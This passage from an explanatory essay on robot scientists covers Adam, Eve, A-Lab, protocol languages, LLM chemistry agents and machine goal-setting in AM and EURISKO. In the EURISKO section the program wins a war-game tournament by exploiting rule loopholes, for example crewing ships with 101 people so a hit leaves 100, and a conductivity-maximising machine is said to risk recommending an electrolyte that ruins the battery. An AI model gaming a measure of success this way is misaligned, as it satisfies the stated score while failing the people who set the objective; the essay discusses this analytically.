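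1. Fit a model to all the results so far, giving a prediction μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for each untried option *x*.
2. Score each option with a formula that rewards both, such as μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where κ sets how much the machine values exploring.
3. Test the option with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

Suppose the model predicts an activity of 70 for one compound, with an uncertainty of 5, and 60 for another, with an uncertainty of 20. With κ at 0, the machine picks the first compound. With κ at 1, the scores are 75 and 80, so it picks the second. If the second compound's measured activity is only 40, the model lowers its predictions for similar compounds, and the machine tests different ones instead. Another common scoring formula, expected improvement, calculates how far an option is likely to exceed the best result so far, counting any shortfall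 as zero.

Coley and colleagues class Eve's treatment of uncertainty as frequentist rather than Bayesian, though its cycle has much the same form. They also found that few systems weighed uncertainty so formally. Systems more commonly tested whatever the current model predicted would be best, which amounts to setting κ to 0.

Eve chose from a fixed library of 14,400 compounds and began by testing 4,800 of them, picked at random. Testing the whole library would have been affordable, so the benefit of choosing well was limited. Coley and colleagues estimate that studies like this reduce the number of experiments by perhaps two to ten times. King, Peter and Courtney used an economic model to show that selecting compounds this way was usually cheaper than testing everything. They consider Eve's most significant discovery to be that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of toothpaste, blocks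 an essential process in malaria parasites.

Adam and Eve are both at level 3, but they produce different kinds of results. Adam produces a statement about a gene, which can be true or false and goes straight into a model of how yeast works. Eve produces a list of active compounds and a formula that predicts activity, and somebody still has to work out why the compounds are active. King traces AI scientists back to Adam and self-driving laboratories back to Eve. The six-level scale doesn't reflect this difference, because either kind of result can guide the next experiment.

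### A-Lab and the disputed materials

A-Lab, which is on Kramer and colleagues' list of robot scientists, shows what can happen when a machine closes the loop but analyses its results poorly. Its builders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described it in *Nature* in 2023. A-Lab makes inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates, and its builders gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Programs trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and heating temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders and examined the products with X-rays, and software identified the compounds from the X-ray patterns. If less than half of a product was the target, a learning algorithm proposed another recipe based on what had formed instead.

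After 17 days the builders reported 41 successes out of 58. The initial recipes accounted for 35 of them, and the learning algorithm found recipes for the other six. Most of the successes therefore didn't depend on the loop, and without it the success rate would have been 60 per cent instead of 71.

A group of chemists led by Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Their main objection was that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known, disordered compounds that the software had mistaken for the ones predicted by calculation. In the predicted compounds, each kind of metal atom occupies its own positions, whereas in disordered compounds the same metals are scattered at random over those positions, and the two arrangements can produce very similar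 X-ray patterns. The chemists also judged that automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robotics and the planning, but a weaker one of the paper, which had "novel materials" in its title. The critics were right to judge the paper by that claim.

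The dispute does not change A-Lab's level, but in a closed loop a wrong analysis affects later experiments too. When the software mistook a known compound for the target, the machine recorded a success and stopped looking for a better recipe. A chemist who checked the patterns between rounds could have caught the error and kept the search going, but the loop would no longer have been closed.

### The people around the loop

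Adam's builders wrote that, once the equipment and software were in place, cycles of simple experiments needed no human *intellectual* intervention. Adam could run by itself for a few days, but they called its hardware and software "brittle" and advised keeping a technician nearby. Accounts of such machines are often less careful, describing the loop as free of human intervention apart from maintenance and supplies.

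Coley and colleagues call Adam's loop only nearly closed because people moved its plates. That description seems to fit the 2004 robot better than Adam, which had arms to move them. In either case, moving a plate is not a scientific decision, and neither is refilling the glue machine's bottles.

Routine work can still take up much of the time. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *'Self-driving lab' speeds protein discovery process* describes four programs that each designed three new enzyme sequences per round for 20 rounds. All four found enzymes that tolerate temperatures at least 12°C higher than natural ones do. But the ten-year-old laboratory robot kept breaking down, and new parts arrived two and a half months late. The team eventually sent the robotic work to a laboratory in California.

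People make more important decisions before the loop starts. Coley and colleagues note that nobody could simply ask the systems they reviewed to find a good medicine or an interesting material. In most cases, an expert had to express that goal as a single number for the algorithm to maximise. Experts also chose which options the algorithm could try, and designing a small library of compounds required considerable knowledge of the problem. Each such choice assumes that the permitted options include a good answer. Coley and colleagues conclude that one could argue even the best systems have "yet to 'discover' despite being incredibly useful as laboratory assistants".

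For Adam, the preparation included the model of yeast's chemistry, a database of genes and a collection of yeast strains with single genes deleted. Specifying the hardware alone took more than six months. People also did much of the work after the loop finished. They purified proteins, bred strains with two genes missing to test the conclusions further, and searched the literature for each gene. They also wrote the article, which they described as merely a readable summary of the machine's formal record.

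Adam's builders anticipated the objection that their setup already implied the answers, leaving nothing to discover. They replied that the new knowledge was modest but not trivial. A stronger reply is that the setup determined which hypotheses Adam could form, but not which were true. The builders did not know in advance how yeast without YER152C would grow, and the program did not contain that information. One of the 20 hypotheses had neither earlier support nor a clear result from Adam. The objection is partly right, because the setup did limit what Adam could find. The mistake over BCY1 shows that Adam could never have discovered a control mechanism.

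The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams made a broader criticism in a letter to *Science* in June 2009. They accepted that machines might contribute to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which works within an accepted theory. But they saw "no mechanism by which [machines] could create a Kuhnian revolution", the replacement of one basic theory by another (quoted in *Communications of the ACM*). They also thought that normal science adds little to knowledge.

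Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), in *Make way for robot scientists*, replied for Adam's builders that this dismisses the vast bulk of science as unimportant. They agreed that nobody could yet automate a scientific revolution but denied that this proved it impossible. They argued that chess computers improved gradually to world-champion level, and that scientific ability likewise runs in a continuous range from Adam to Darwin and Newton. They added that people and machines might together achieve revolutions that neither could alone.

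Their first point is convincing, since most research that anyone relies on is normal science. The comparison with chess is less convincing, because a chess program never has to invent a new piece or decide what counts as winning, while a scientific revolution may require new concepts and new kinds of measurement. King himself later told Communications of the ACM that Adam knew far more facts than any person but lacked the deep understanding needed to use concepts in novel ways. None of this affects whether Adam's loop was closed, because a machine can close a loop around a very small problem, and Anderson and Abrahams were objecting to how far a machine could go within a problem that people had set.

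Preparation matters more when the problem changes. The loop lets a machine test one gene after another without further decisions from its builders, so the setup work is spread over thousands of experiments. Adam's builders would have had to extend the model, and probably add new kinds of measurement, to study control mechanisms in yeast. They would also have needed new strains, new growth conditions and a new map of the organism's chemistry to study another organism.

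## When does a system stop being restricted to one domain?

When King's group turned from yeast genetics to drug screening, they built a second machine instead of extending Adam. Level 4 requires a single system to run the full discovery cycle in several domains. Kramer and colleagues don't define a domain, so anyone applying the scale has to decide how different two pieces of work must be to count as separate domains.

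### Four ways to tell domains apart

Two pieces of work might belong to different domains because they use different instruments, draw on different background knowledge, test different forms of hypothesis or measure success differently. Whether the move from Adam to Eve counts as a change of domain depends on which of these differences matter.

| Test | Adam: yeast genetics | Eve: drug screening | Different? |
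|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Liquid handlers, robot arms, plate readers and a freezer of yeast strains | Similar machinery, with a library of compounds | Slightly |
| Background knowledge | A logical model of yeast's chemistry, and databases of gene sequences | The structures of compounds and their measured activity | Yes |
| Form of hypothesis | A certain gene encodes a certain enzyme | A formula predicts a compound's activity from its structure | Yes |
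| Measure of success | The evidence supports the statement about the gene | The machine finds active compounds in few tests | Yes |

Instruments are a poor guide to a system's domain. King's group hardly changed domain if judged by instruments alone, because a plate reader works the same way whether its wells hold yeast, an enzyme or a dye. A new instrument doesn't imply a new domain either, since a yeast biologist who buys a microscope can use it to keep studying yeast.

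The form of the hypothesis is more revealing, but it can stay the same when the subject obviously changes. When the glue machine takes up seedlings, it still tests whether an additive changes some measured quantity, and why. A laboratory that only optimises is an even clearer case, because it fits a formula relating settings to a score, and the formula could describe solar cells or cakes. King points out that a system able to vary only numerical parameters can find only hypotheses that parameter settings can express. This limit doesn't confine the system to one subject.

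The measure of success changes too easily to define a domain. If a company wants the strongest glue in spring and the cheapest in autumn, the subject is still glue even though the measure has changed.

Defining a domain by the background knowledge it requires comes closest to what scientists usually mean by the word. Research on glue and research on seedlings are in different domains because knowing about one helps little with the other. The boundary is still a matter of degree, but by this definition a chemistry robot does not enter a second domain just by trying a few catalysts.

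A later use of Eve shows why a change of domain isn't enough for level 4. King describes a 2022 study that used Eve to check claims from published papers on cancer biology, with two experimental teams and breast-cancer cells. The study found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable, and that 22 held up when the conditions changed. Eve had arguably entered a second domain, since the hypotheses were now other people's claims and success meant reproducing their results. But King calls the testing semi-automated. Level 4 requires the closed loop in each domain, and people still did part of the work in this one.

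### The experiment nobody listed

Existing systems run a small, stereotyped set of experiments because they can't yet produce a protocol (the ordered list of actions that make up an experiment) to test a given hypothesis with a given set of laboratory equipment. Kramer and colleagues consider this unsolved task central to experimental science.

King adds background knowledge and the available materials to the system's inputs. He also requires that the possible results distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. This matters because a protocol can run perfectly and give the same result whichever hypothesis is true.

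Adam's task was much easier, because it only had to choose the details of one type of growth test. The 2004 robot chose from a list short enough for its program to score every entry.

A system that isn't given a list of options has to generate them before it can score them. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory work using 26 types of action, such as transferring liquid and incubating. These allow about 140 trillion different ten-step sequences, even before volumes and temperatures are chosen, and nearly all of them would be pointless. To find a useful one, a system has to predict what each action does to the sample and what the instruments would then measure under each rival hypothesis.

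Adam's builders had to solve this harder problem themselves when they checked some of its results on purified proteins. Adam could state the hypothesis but could not run that experiment.

Kramer and colleagues think a solution needs machine-readable descriptions of general scientific knowledge, what each instrument does and how protocols work. It also needs planning software to generate experiments, and compilers to translate them into commands for particular machines.

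Funding and career incentives also keep laboratories specialized. The automation industry developed around running large numbers of similar experiments, especially for drug companies and clinical laboratories. Canty, Bennett and colleagues report in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that, in universities, funders mostly pay for scientific results rather than infrastructure, and students find it harder to earn a doctorate by building tools. Research groups therefore tend to build equipment for one application. Few manufacturers readily provide interfaces that let other programs control their instruments, and many of those interfaces are poorly documented.

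Measurement is often narrow too. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) note that automated laboratories often judge a reaction by a single built-in technique, whereas chemists working by hand rarely rely on one measurement. Better planning software wouldn't fix this, because a laboratory can't test a hypothesis whose consequences it can't measure.

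### Language models with chemistry tools

In 2023 two groups tried to make laboratory software more flexible by using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to control it. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built Coscientist, described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). It could search the web, read technical documentation, run code and operate automated equipment. It planned a procedure and wrote the commands to carry it out. They demonstrated it on six tasks, including improving a palladium-catalysed cross-coupling, a common type of reaction for joining two molecules.

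The other system, ChemCrow, had 18 expert-designed chemistry tools. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that it planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts, which are small organic molecules that speed up reactions. Human graders gave its answers 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy, against 4.79 for GPT-4 alone, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*.

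Both systems could start a new task from a written request, which neither Adam nor Eve could do. But their tasks were all in chemistry, and people had supplied the tools. King judges that such systems generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data, which is useful but falls short of inventing an experiment.

Language models have improved greatly since then, but laboratory procedure remains a weak point. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published protocol, and tested nine models on the same kinds of change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.2 per cent of the available marks, and the others scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. Adapting a protocol should be easier than designing one from a hypothesis, because it starts from an experiment that already works.

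An executable protocol must also suit the equipment. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which language models sent 607 protocols to an automated chemistry laboratory's workstations. Experts judged only 24.9 per cent of the protocols executable. The models had trouble staying within vessel, volume and safety limits.

### Protocols that run on different machines

Written protocols leave out many details that a biologist fills in from experience but a robot must be given as numbers. King quotes an instruction to incubate yeast "with shaking overnight", which could mean 12 hours or 24, and 20 revolutions a minute or 400.

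Protocol languages, such as XDL for chemical synthesis and LabOP for biology, make these details explicit and separate the experiment from the machine that performs it. They work rather like programming languages, in which the same program can be compiled to run on different computers.

In Li and colleagues' system, a language model first checks the written protocol for errors and gaps. The software then turns the text into a graph of operations that names no devices. An instruction to add 100 microlitres of dye to every occupied well, for example, becomes one operation with 17 targets, and then 17 transfers. Next, the software searches 45 supported devices for a suitable machine and checks the generated code against that machine's limits. If no device can do a step, a person does it.

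Such a language makes an experiment easier to move between laboratories, but it can't give a laboratory an ability that its machines lack. Translation can also change the science. King notes that "mix" might mean stirring, shaking or repeatedly drawing liquid into a pipette and pushing it out, and these are not always equivalent. A compiler handles only the last part of protocol design, after something else has worked out what to test and how.

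### Robots that use ordinary instruments

A robot that can move around and use instruments made for people doesn't need a purpose-built production line. In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group in Liverpool reported a mobile robot that searched for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water using light. The robot, about 1.75 metres tall according to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis*, moved between eight workstations and ran 688 experiments. According to *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis*, the search covered ten variables and took eight days, but the system took two years to develop.

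The robot could reach many instruments, but its search used neither existing chemical knowledge nor theory. Its builders acknowledged this limitation, according to *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind*. A language model without laboratory equipment has the opposite limitation, because it has extensive chemical knowledge but cannot carry out experiments.

Such robots have remained slow to set up. The later mobile-robot laboratory of Dai and colleagues used unmodified instruments, and Xu and colleagues report that developing and debugging its workflow took more than a year. In 2026 several groups tried to shorten this work by having language models write the robot's programs on the spot.

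One advantage of a program is that it can adapt to a new laboratory. In *WetRobo* (2026), a language model that writes code completed a task with a bottle cap in two laboratories. A neural network trained on demonstrations from the first laboratory succeeded there but failed in the second.

Xu and colleagues tested a broader range of work with one robot arm and Claude Opus 5.5. Their hot plate had no computer connection, so the arm turned its knob while a camera read the display. The model read the manufacturer's help files for an electrical measurement instrument, wrote a program to control it and completed its first measurement within 14.5 minutes, not counting waits for the operator. It saved programs from four simpler tasks and reused most of them to make and test a conductive gel. The gels from two moulds had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, compared with 0.71 for one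 the researchers made by hand.

The types of operation in these tasks account for 55 to 63 per cent of the steps in three collections of laboratory protocols. One missing operation can stop a whole experiment, so the robot could not necessarily run half of all protocols. If each step independently had a 60 per cent chance of being a type the robot had tried, about 0.6 per cent of ten-step protocols would consist entirely of those types. Real protocols tend to repeat the same operations, so the true share is probably higher. But the robot has poured water and heated a beaker, and it may not be able to pour or heat anything else. Xu and colleagues used one bench and ran each condition once.

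*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to widen the range of tasks a laboratory can do. Its system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compares a scientific goal with what the laboratory can already do and develops the missing abilities. It practises in a simulated copy of the laboratory, then refines its movements on the real equipment. In one case it learned to open the spring-loaded drawer of an analytical instrument designed for manual use. In another it found that an experiment needed a holder for sample vials, so it designed one, printed it in plastic and used a robot arm to install it.

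The system also connected a pipetting robot, a plate sealer and an optical reader to make quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. The experiment tested a grid of 48 recipes on one plate and did not use the results to choose a second round. The laboratory therefore gained new procedures but did not run a closed loop in a new domain.

People set the scientific goals and supervised the physical work. An operator helped establish how deep a needle should go, and people had to intervene when the software agents kept disagreeing. The system coordinated several robots to prepare solutions, and moved samples between floors of a building, only in simulation. Still, it did some preparation of the kind that Adam's builders had to do by hand.

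### Knowing about a domain and working in it

A language model can discuss every science, but the equipment attached to it may perform only a few procedures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI*, call these the "cognitive layer" and the "action layer" of automated science. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

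*BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system for biology that shows the gap. Its language models read the biomedical literature, write protocols and propose drugs, but its equipment can perform only 13 types of action. It closed the loop on one problem, the conditions for growing retinal organoids, small pieces of laboratory-grown tissue that resemble the retina. Over three rounds, the system adjusted six factors, and the average score for the tissue's appearance rose from 0.435 to 0.923. It also suggested six existing drugs that might protect such tissue from injury, but researchers tested those themselves, so the system closed the loop only in tissue culture.

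Level 4 requires a system to work across domains, not just know about them, because its definition starts with the closed loop, which includes running experiments and analysing the results. A domain should count only if the system completes every step of the loop in that domain. If a system can form hypotheses in thirty fields, run tests in three and analyse the results in two of those three, it works in two domains.

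Kramer and colleagues don't spell this out, so a developer could connect a language model to a single pipetting robot and claim that the system covers every subject the model can discuss. Counting the procedures a system can perform would also give the wrong answer. A robot arm might pour, heat, weigh and take electrical measurements, all to make one type of gel, while another robot that only mixes liquids and measures their colour could study enzymes, dyes and polluted water.

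The definition of level 4 does not require a system to invent a new type of experiment. A system might therefore meet the domain condition without solving the protocol-design problem, by running a few standard experiments in several sciences.

The definition also doesn't specify who must prepare the system for each domain. If people supply a new model, a new list of experiments and a new measure of success for each domain, the result is much like several level 3 systems sharing equipment. The system would technically work in several domains, but only because people had adapted it to each one. Anyone claiming that a system meets the condition should therefore list the domains in which it has closed the loop and say what people had to rebuild between them.

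## In what sense can a machine set its own research goals?

To reach level 4, a system that closes the loop in several domains must also have a "limited ability to set its own goals". Kramer and colleagues give no example of a goal that would qualify. The glue machine's possible choices ranged from picking an additive to switching to paint, and a fuller list of such choices shows how far level 3 systems go.

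### Six kinds of goal

For example, a laboratory might be looking for a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries charged atoms between a battery's electrodes. Ordinary electrolytes thicken in the cold, which slows charging. The laboratory's machine mixes solvents, salts and additives and tests the results. A person or a machine has to make six kinds of choices, listed here from narrowest to broadest.

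| Kind of goal | In the electrolyte laboratory | Who sets it at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Next experiment | Try 30 per cent of a certain solvent instead of 20 | The machine |
| Hypothesis | That solvent makes the liquid too thick in the cold | The machine, in a form that people fixed |
| Subsidiary question | Why do two mixtures that conduct equally well age at different rates? | Usually people |
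| Measure of success | Conductivity at −20°C, or the capacity left after 500 charges | People |
| Research objective | An electrolyte for batteries that charge in the cold | People |
| Judgement of which problems matter | Whether cold charging deserves more work than preventing battery fires | People |

Level 3 systems stop at or just after the hypothesis. They can also generate questions of a type their builders planned for, as Adam did when it listed enzymes with no known gene. The question about ageing is harder to generate because nobody instructed the machine to compare how mixtures age. It would have to detect that two results are inconsistent and treat the inconsistency as something to investigate.

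The measure of success matters because a very conductive liquid can attack the electrodes, so a machine that maximises conductivity may recommend an electrolyte that ruins the battery. A chemist would see this and start measuring durability too. A machine that made the same correction would be deciding what counts as a better electrolyte, though the company would still have given it the objective. Takahashi places this ability just below choosing the objective itself. At this level, people decide what the research is for, and the system works out how to value what each experiment might reveal.

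Choosing an objective means picking one subject from unlimited possibilities. Takahashi calls this choice a value judgement, even when the motive is only curiosity. He therefore distinguishes autonomy from spontaneity. An autonomous system pursues a goal without supervision, wherever the goal came from, while a spontaneous one generates new goals that nobody explicitly programmed. The electrolyte machine at level 3 is autonomous but not spontaneous.

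The best guide to the word "limited" is a later scale by King, who also worked on the six-level one. At its fourth level, a system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain, while people set the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. The system does not identify important problems until the fifth level. If the six-level scale means the same thing by "limited", a system with limited goal-setting formulates its own subsidiary questions but does not judge which problems matter.

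Even then, a subsidiary question may be only a step towards somebody else's objective. The electrolyte machine is still pursuing the company's goal if it studies ageing because fast ageing would rule out a candidate. If it continues after ruling out every candidate, it has either acquired a goal of its own or failed to stop, and telling these apart requires a record of why it chose the question. The system must also act on its choice. A chatbot can name an important problem in battery chemistry when asked, but it hasn't set a goal unless it then works on that problem.

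### AM's agenda

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s, explored elementary mathematics with no theorem to prove and no set endpoint. Its only goal was to work on whatever its rules rated most interesting, and it recorded a reason for everything it did.

AM kept an agenda of small tasks, such as checking examples of prime numbers. Each task came with one or more reasons for doing it, and each reason had a rating between 0 and 1,000. AM combined them in a formula:

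priority = *S* × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

AM calculated *S* by squaring the ratings of the reasons, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by 1,000, with a maximum of 1. *A* is the worth of the action, *F* is the worth of the aspect of the concept it deals with, and *C* is the worth of the concept itself. Suppose there are four reasons to check examples of primes, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which makes *S* 0.648. If checking is worth 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the part of the formula in brackets comes to 630, and multiplying it by *S* gives a priority of 408. AM ran the task with the highest priority and gave it one second of computing time for every 10 points of priority, so this task would get about 40 seconds.

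AM generated new tasks using 243 rules of thumb. One rule was to look for a looser test when a test almost always failed. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists, only two pairs were equal, so this rule added the task of generalising equality. The task's rating was 363, three times the ratio of failures to successes. One of the resulting looser tests was whether two lists have the same length.

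AM then moved on to arithmetic. It arrived at multiplication by four routes, and when these proved equivalent, its rules raised the worth it assigned to multiplication. It defined prime numbers and proposed that every number has a unique set of prime factors, which is true. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It defined raising to a power, but found no obvious properties and stopped exploring it.

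In the electrolyte laboratory, choices like these would be subsidiary questions and perhaps small objectives. The standards behind AM's choices came from Lenat, who wrote the rules, the starting concepts and every formula for rating a reason. AM could not write new rating formulas, and the reasons were English phrases that it could compare but not analyse. A user could also interrupt and pick a different task from those near the top of the agenda.

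AM did worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. Lenat thought this was because rules of thumb mostly summarize past experience, so a program that has just invented a concept has no good rules for judging it. AM had to decide immediately whether a new idea was worth pursuing, though often only later work could show that.

### How much of AM was Lenat?

The dispute over AM is about whether the program found interesting mathematics itself or was led there by Lenat, perhaps unintentionally. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. AM produced its best results after moving from sets to numbers. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) cite Ritchie and Hanna's evidence that this move came from carefully crafted knowledge, and say that the evidence makes people less willing to accept AM as creative.

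Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) explains how AM arrived at numbers. One of AM's rules took two tests, equality and the looser "same length", and looked for a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal. It found one by replacing every item with the symbol T, so a list of two animals and a list of two colours both became a pair of Ts. These strings of Ts behave like whole numbers, and Lenat named the concept "Numbers". AM used the rule only once. Haase shows that it could hardly have done more, since it recognised only a few built-in ways of grouping lists and could not work on the concepts it produced.

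Some of Lenat's experiments with AM supported him. Changing the 5 per cent threshold for "almost always failed" to 1 or 25 per cent made virtually no difference to what AM did. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from geometry, AM was almost as productive there as in its original domain. A program tuned to one path should have been more fragile. But in other experiments a few concepts, especially equality, had a very large effect on AM's behaviour, and AM's path to numbers began with equality.

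Lenat also conceded that his account of the program had been sloppy in places, and that many of the 243 rules did not exist separately in the code because he had merged them into about 150, some very large. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown published a reply about why AM had seemed to work. Lenat had already given the core of the explanation in *EURISKO*, a 1983 article. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program and altered these programs to make new concepts. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a meaningful program often produced another meaningful concept. When Lenat used the same method to alter rules of thumb, which have no such relation to Lisp, the results were almost always useless.

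On this explanation, AM found good ideas mainly because they were unusually common where it searched, and less because of its sense of what is interesting or Lenat's private knowledge of where to go. That fits the evidence better than the suspicion that Lenat scripted the whole route, but it is also a reason not to expect the same method to choose good questions in chemistry. A rule that worked once, at the most important step, is also hard to count as a general ability. Lenat counted an idea of AM's as new only if neither the program's author nor its user already knew it, because either might have unconsciously steered the program towards it.

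No experiment settled the matter. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because follow-up studies had not established why it succeeded and failed. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that very little later work built on AM and that its behaviour was difficult to replicate or extend.

### EURISKO and the choice of topic

EURISKO, AM's successor, could create new rules of thumb as well as new concepts. AM had one agenda, but EURISKO had a separate agenda for each topic, such as number theory or games, so it also chose which topic to work on. It worked on a topic for anything from minutes to days of computing time, then chose again. Lenat made it stay with a topic because fields go through dull stretches between bursts of discovery, and a researcher who leaves at the first dull stretch will make only superficial discoveries in many fields.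 The program could also divide a topic that had grown too large. It once split a war game from other games, then merged the two again days later when it had run out of things to try.

In the war game tournament, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO designed the fleets that won in 1981 and 1982. Most of its opponents in 1981 fielded about 20 large ships with huge guns, while EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Lenat had started by adding 146 concepts by hand and selecting the topic "Games". After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone.

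The winning designs exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat said such findings had little to do with real naval design. EURISKO produced inventive ship designs, but people had chosen winning under those rules as the measure of success, and the program never had to evaluate whether a winning fleet was a good one. The electrolyte machine that maximises conductivity has the same weakness.

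EURISKO was less successful at improving its own rules. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it generated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new rules of thumb, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find in these subjects. More recent software uses a language model to evolve the formula for interestingness, and it is better at discovering elementary number theory with the evolved formulas than with hand-written ones. People still have to decide what makes one formula better than another.

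### Rewards for learning

Other methods replace lists of what is interesting with a single quantity that the machine tries to increase. One such quantity is expected information gain, which a machine can use to choose among tests of a known set of hypotheses. It works well for choosing the next experiment but poorly for choosing a subject, because it ignores how important the answer is. A test of whether an additive doubles a battery's life and a test of whether it turns the liquid yellow may each yield one bit. People also have to supply the hypotheses before there is any uncertainty to reduce.

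A machine could instead seek out whatever it predicts badly. This rewards surprise, but it has a well-known flaw: pure noise is always surprising. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 1991 to reward improvement in prediction instead:

reward = earlier prediction error − later prediction error

Suppose the electrolyte machine can spend next week on any of three lines of work, and has tracked its average error on each.

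| Line of work | Earlier error | Later error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from a faulty sensor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A salt it already understands | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A new additive | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A machine rewarded for surprise studies the faulty sensor forever, while one rewarded for progress studies the additive until its predictions stop improving and then moves to something else. The second machine changes subject without being told to, which is closer to setting its own goals than choosing the next mixture is. But people still supply the sensors, the lines of work it can choose from, the prediction model and the measure of error. The machine also earns just as much reward for learning to predict something useless. And because the reward favours steady progress, the machine might abandon a hard problem during the kind of dull stretch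 that Lenat wanted EURISKO to keep working through.

Active inference combines the search for information with a preference for certain results. It comes from the free-energy principle, a theory which holds that living things keep uncertainty within bounds by reducing errors in their predictions. They can do so by changing their beliefs or by acting on the world. In a common version, a system scores each possible plan by adding two quantities:

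value of a plan = expected information gain + expected value of log *P*(*o*)

Here *o* is what the system would observe, and *P*(*o*) is high for observations it prefers. If the electrolyte machine prefers to observe fast charging in the cold, it will favour mixtures that are likely to charge fast, but it will also test uncertain ones to gain information. If it has no preferences, the second quantity is the same for every plan, and the machine chooses plans only for the information they would provide.

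Takahashi sees active inference as a possible route to spontaneity, because the system acts to test its own model of the world and may find patterns that nobody told it to look for. He also notes that most such approaches remain theoretical. In an engineered system, a person normally writes the preferences and the first version of the model. The research objective is then built in as a preference for certain observations, which is easy to overlook because no line of the program is labelled as the goal.

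### Ideas from language models

A language model can propose a research question without any formula for curiosity, because it has been trained on many texts in which scientists explain why their problems matter and can produce similar text. Some systems add a second stage that ranks the proposals. Co-Scientist, for example, uses several language-model agents to generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses and refine the best ones. King observes that most systems of this kind still depend on curated data, established tools and objectives that people define.

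People's contribution is harder to trace in a language model than it was in AM. Ritchie and Hanna could look for Lenat's influence in his published account of a finite set of rules, and he could answer by explaining how the code worked. A language model's criteria for an interesting question come from millions of documents, and reading the program that runs it would not show which of them shaped a particular proposal. The novelty of an idea is also hard to establish, since the model's training data may include something similar, and by Lenat's standard it isn't enough that the user has never heard of it.

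The best-known test of machine-generated research ideas dates from 2024 and used models that are now old. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford had 49 specialists in natural language processing write research ideas on seven topics, and had a language model generate ideas on the same topics. They put all the ideas into a uniform style to hide their origin, and 79 specialists reviewed them. The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference, though the machine's ideas seemed slightly less feasible.

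In 2025 the same three researchers reported a study in which 43 researchers carried out the ideas, which were assigned at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas then scored the results. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

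The follow-up gives reason for caution about any study in which experts rate proposals alone, including the first one, because some of the originality that reviewers saw in the proposals was no longer apparent after the experiments. Its results are less informative about present-day models, which are far more capable. Neither study tested goal-setting in the broader sense, because the researchers had chosen the seven topics. The language model proposed ideas within a given field, much as the electrolyte machine might propose subsidiary questions about charging in the cold.

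On the broadest kind of goal, King thought in August 2026 that people remain better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable", and that existing systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. King has built such machines for more than twenty years, but this is an assessment rather than a measurement. It also doesn't show that machines choose badly when they do choose, because a laboratory that always gives its machine an objective will never learn how well the machine would have chosen one.

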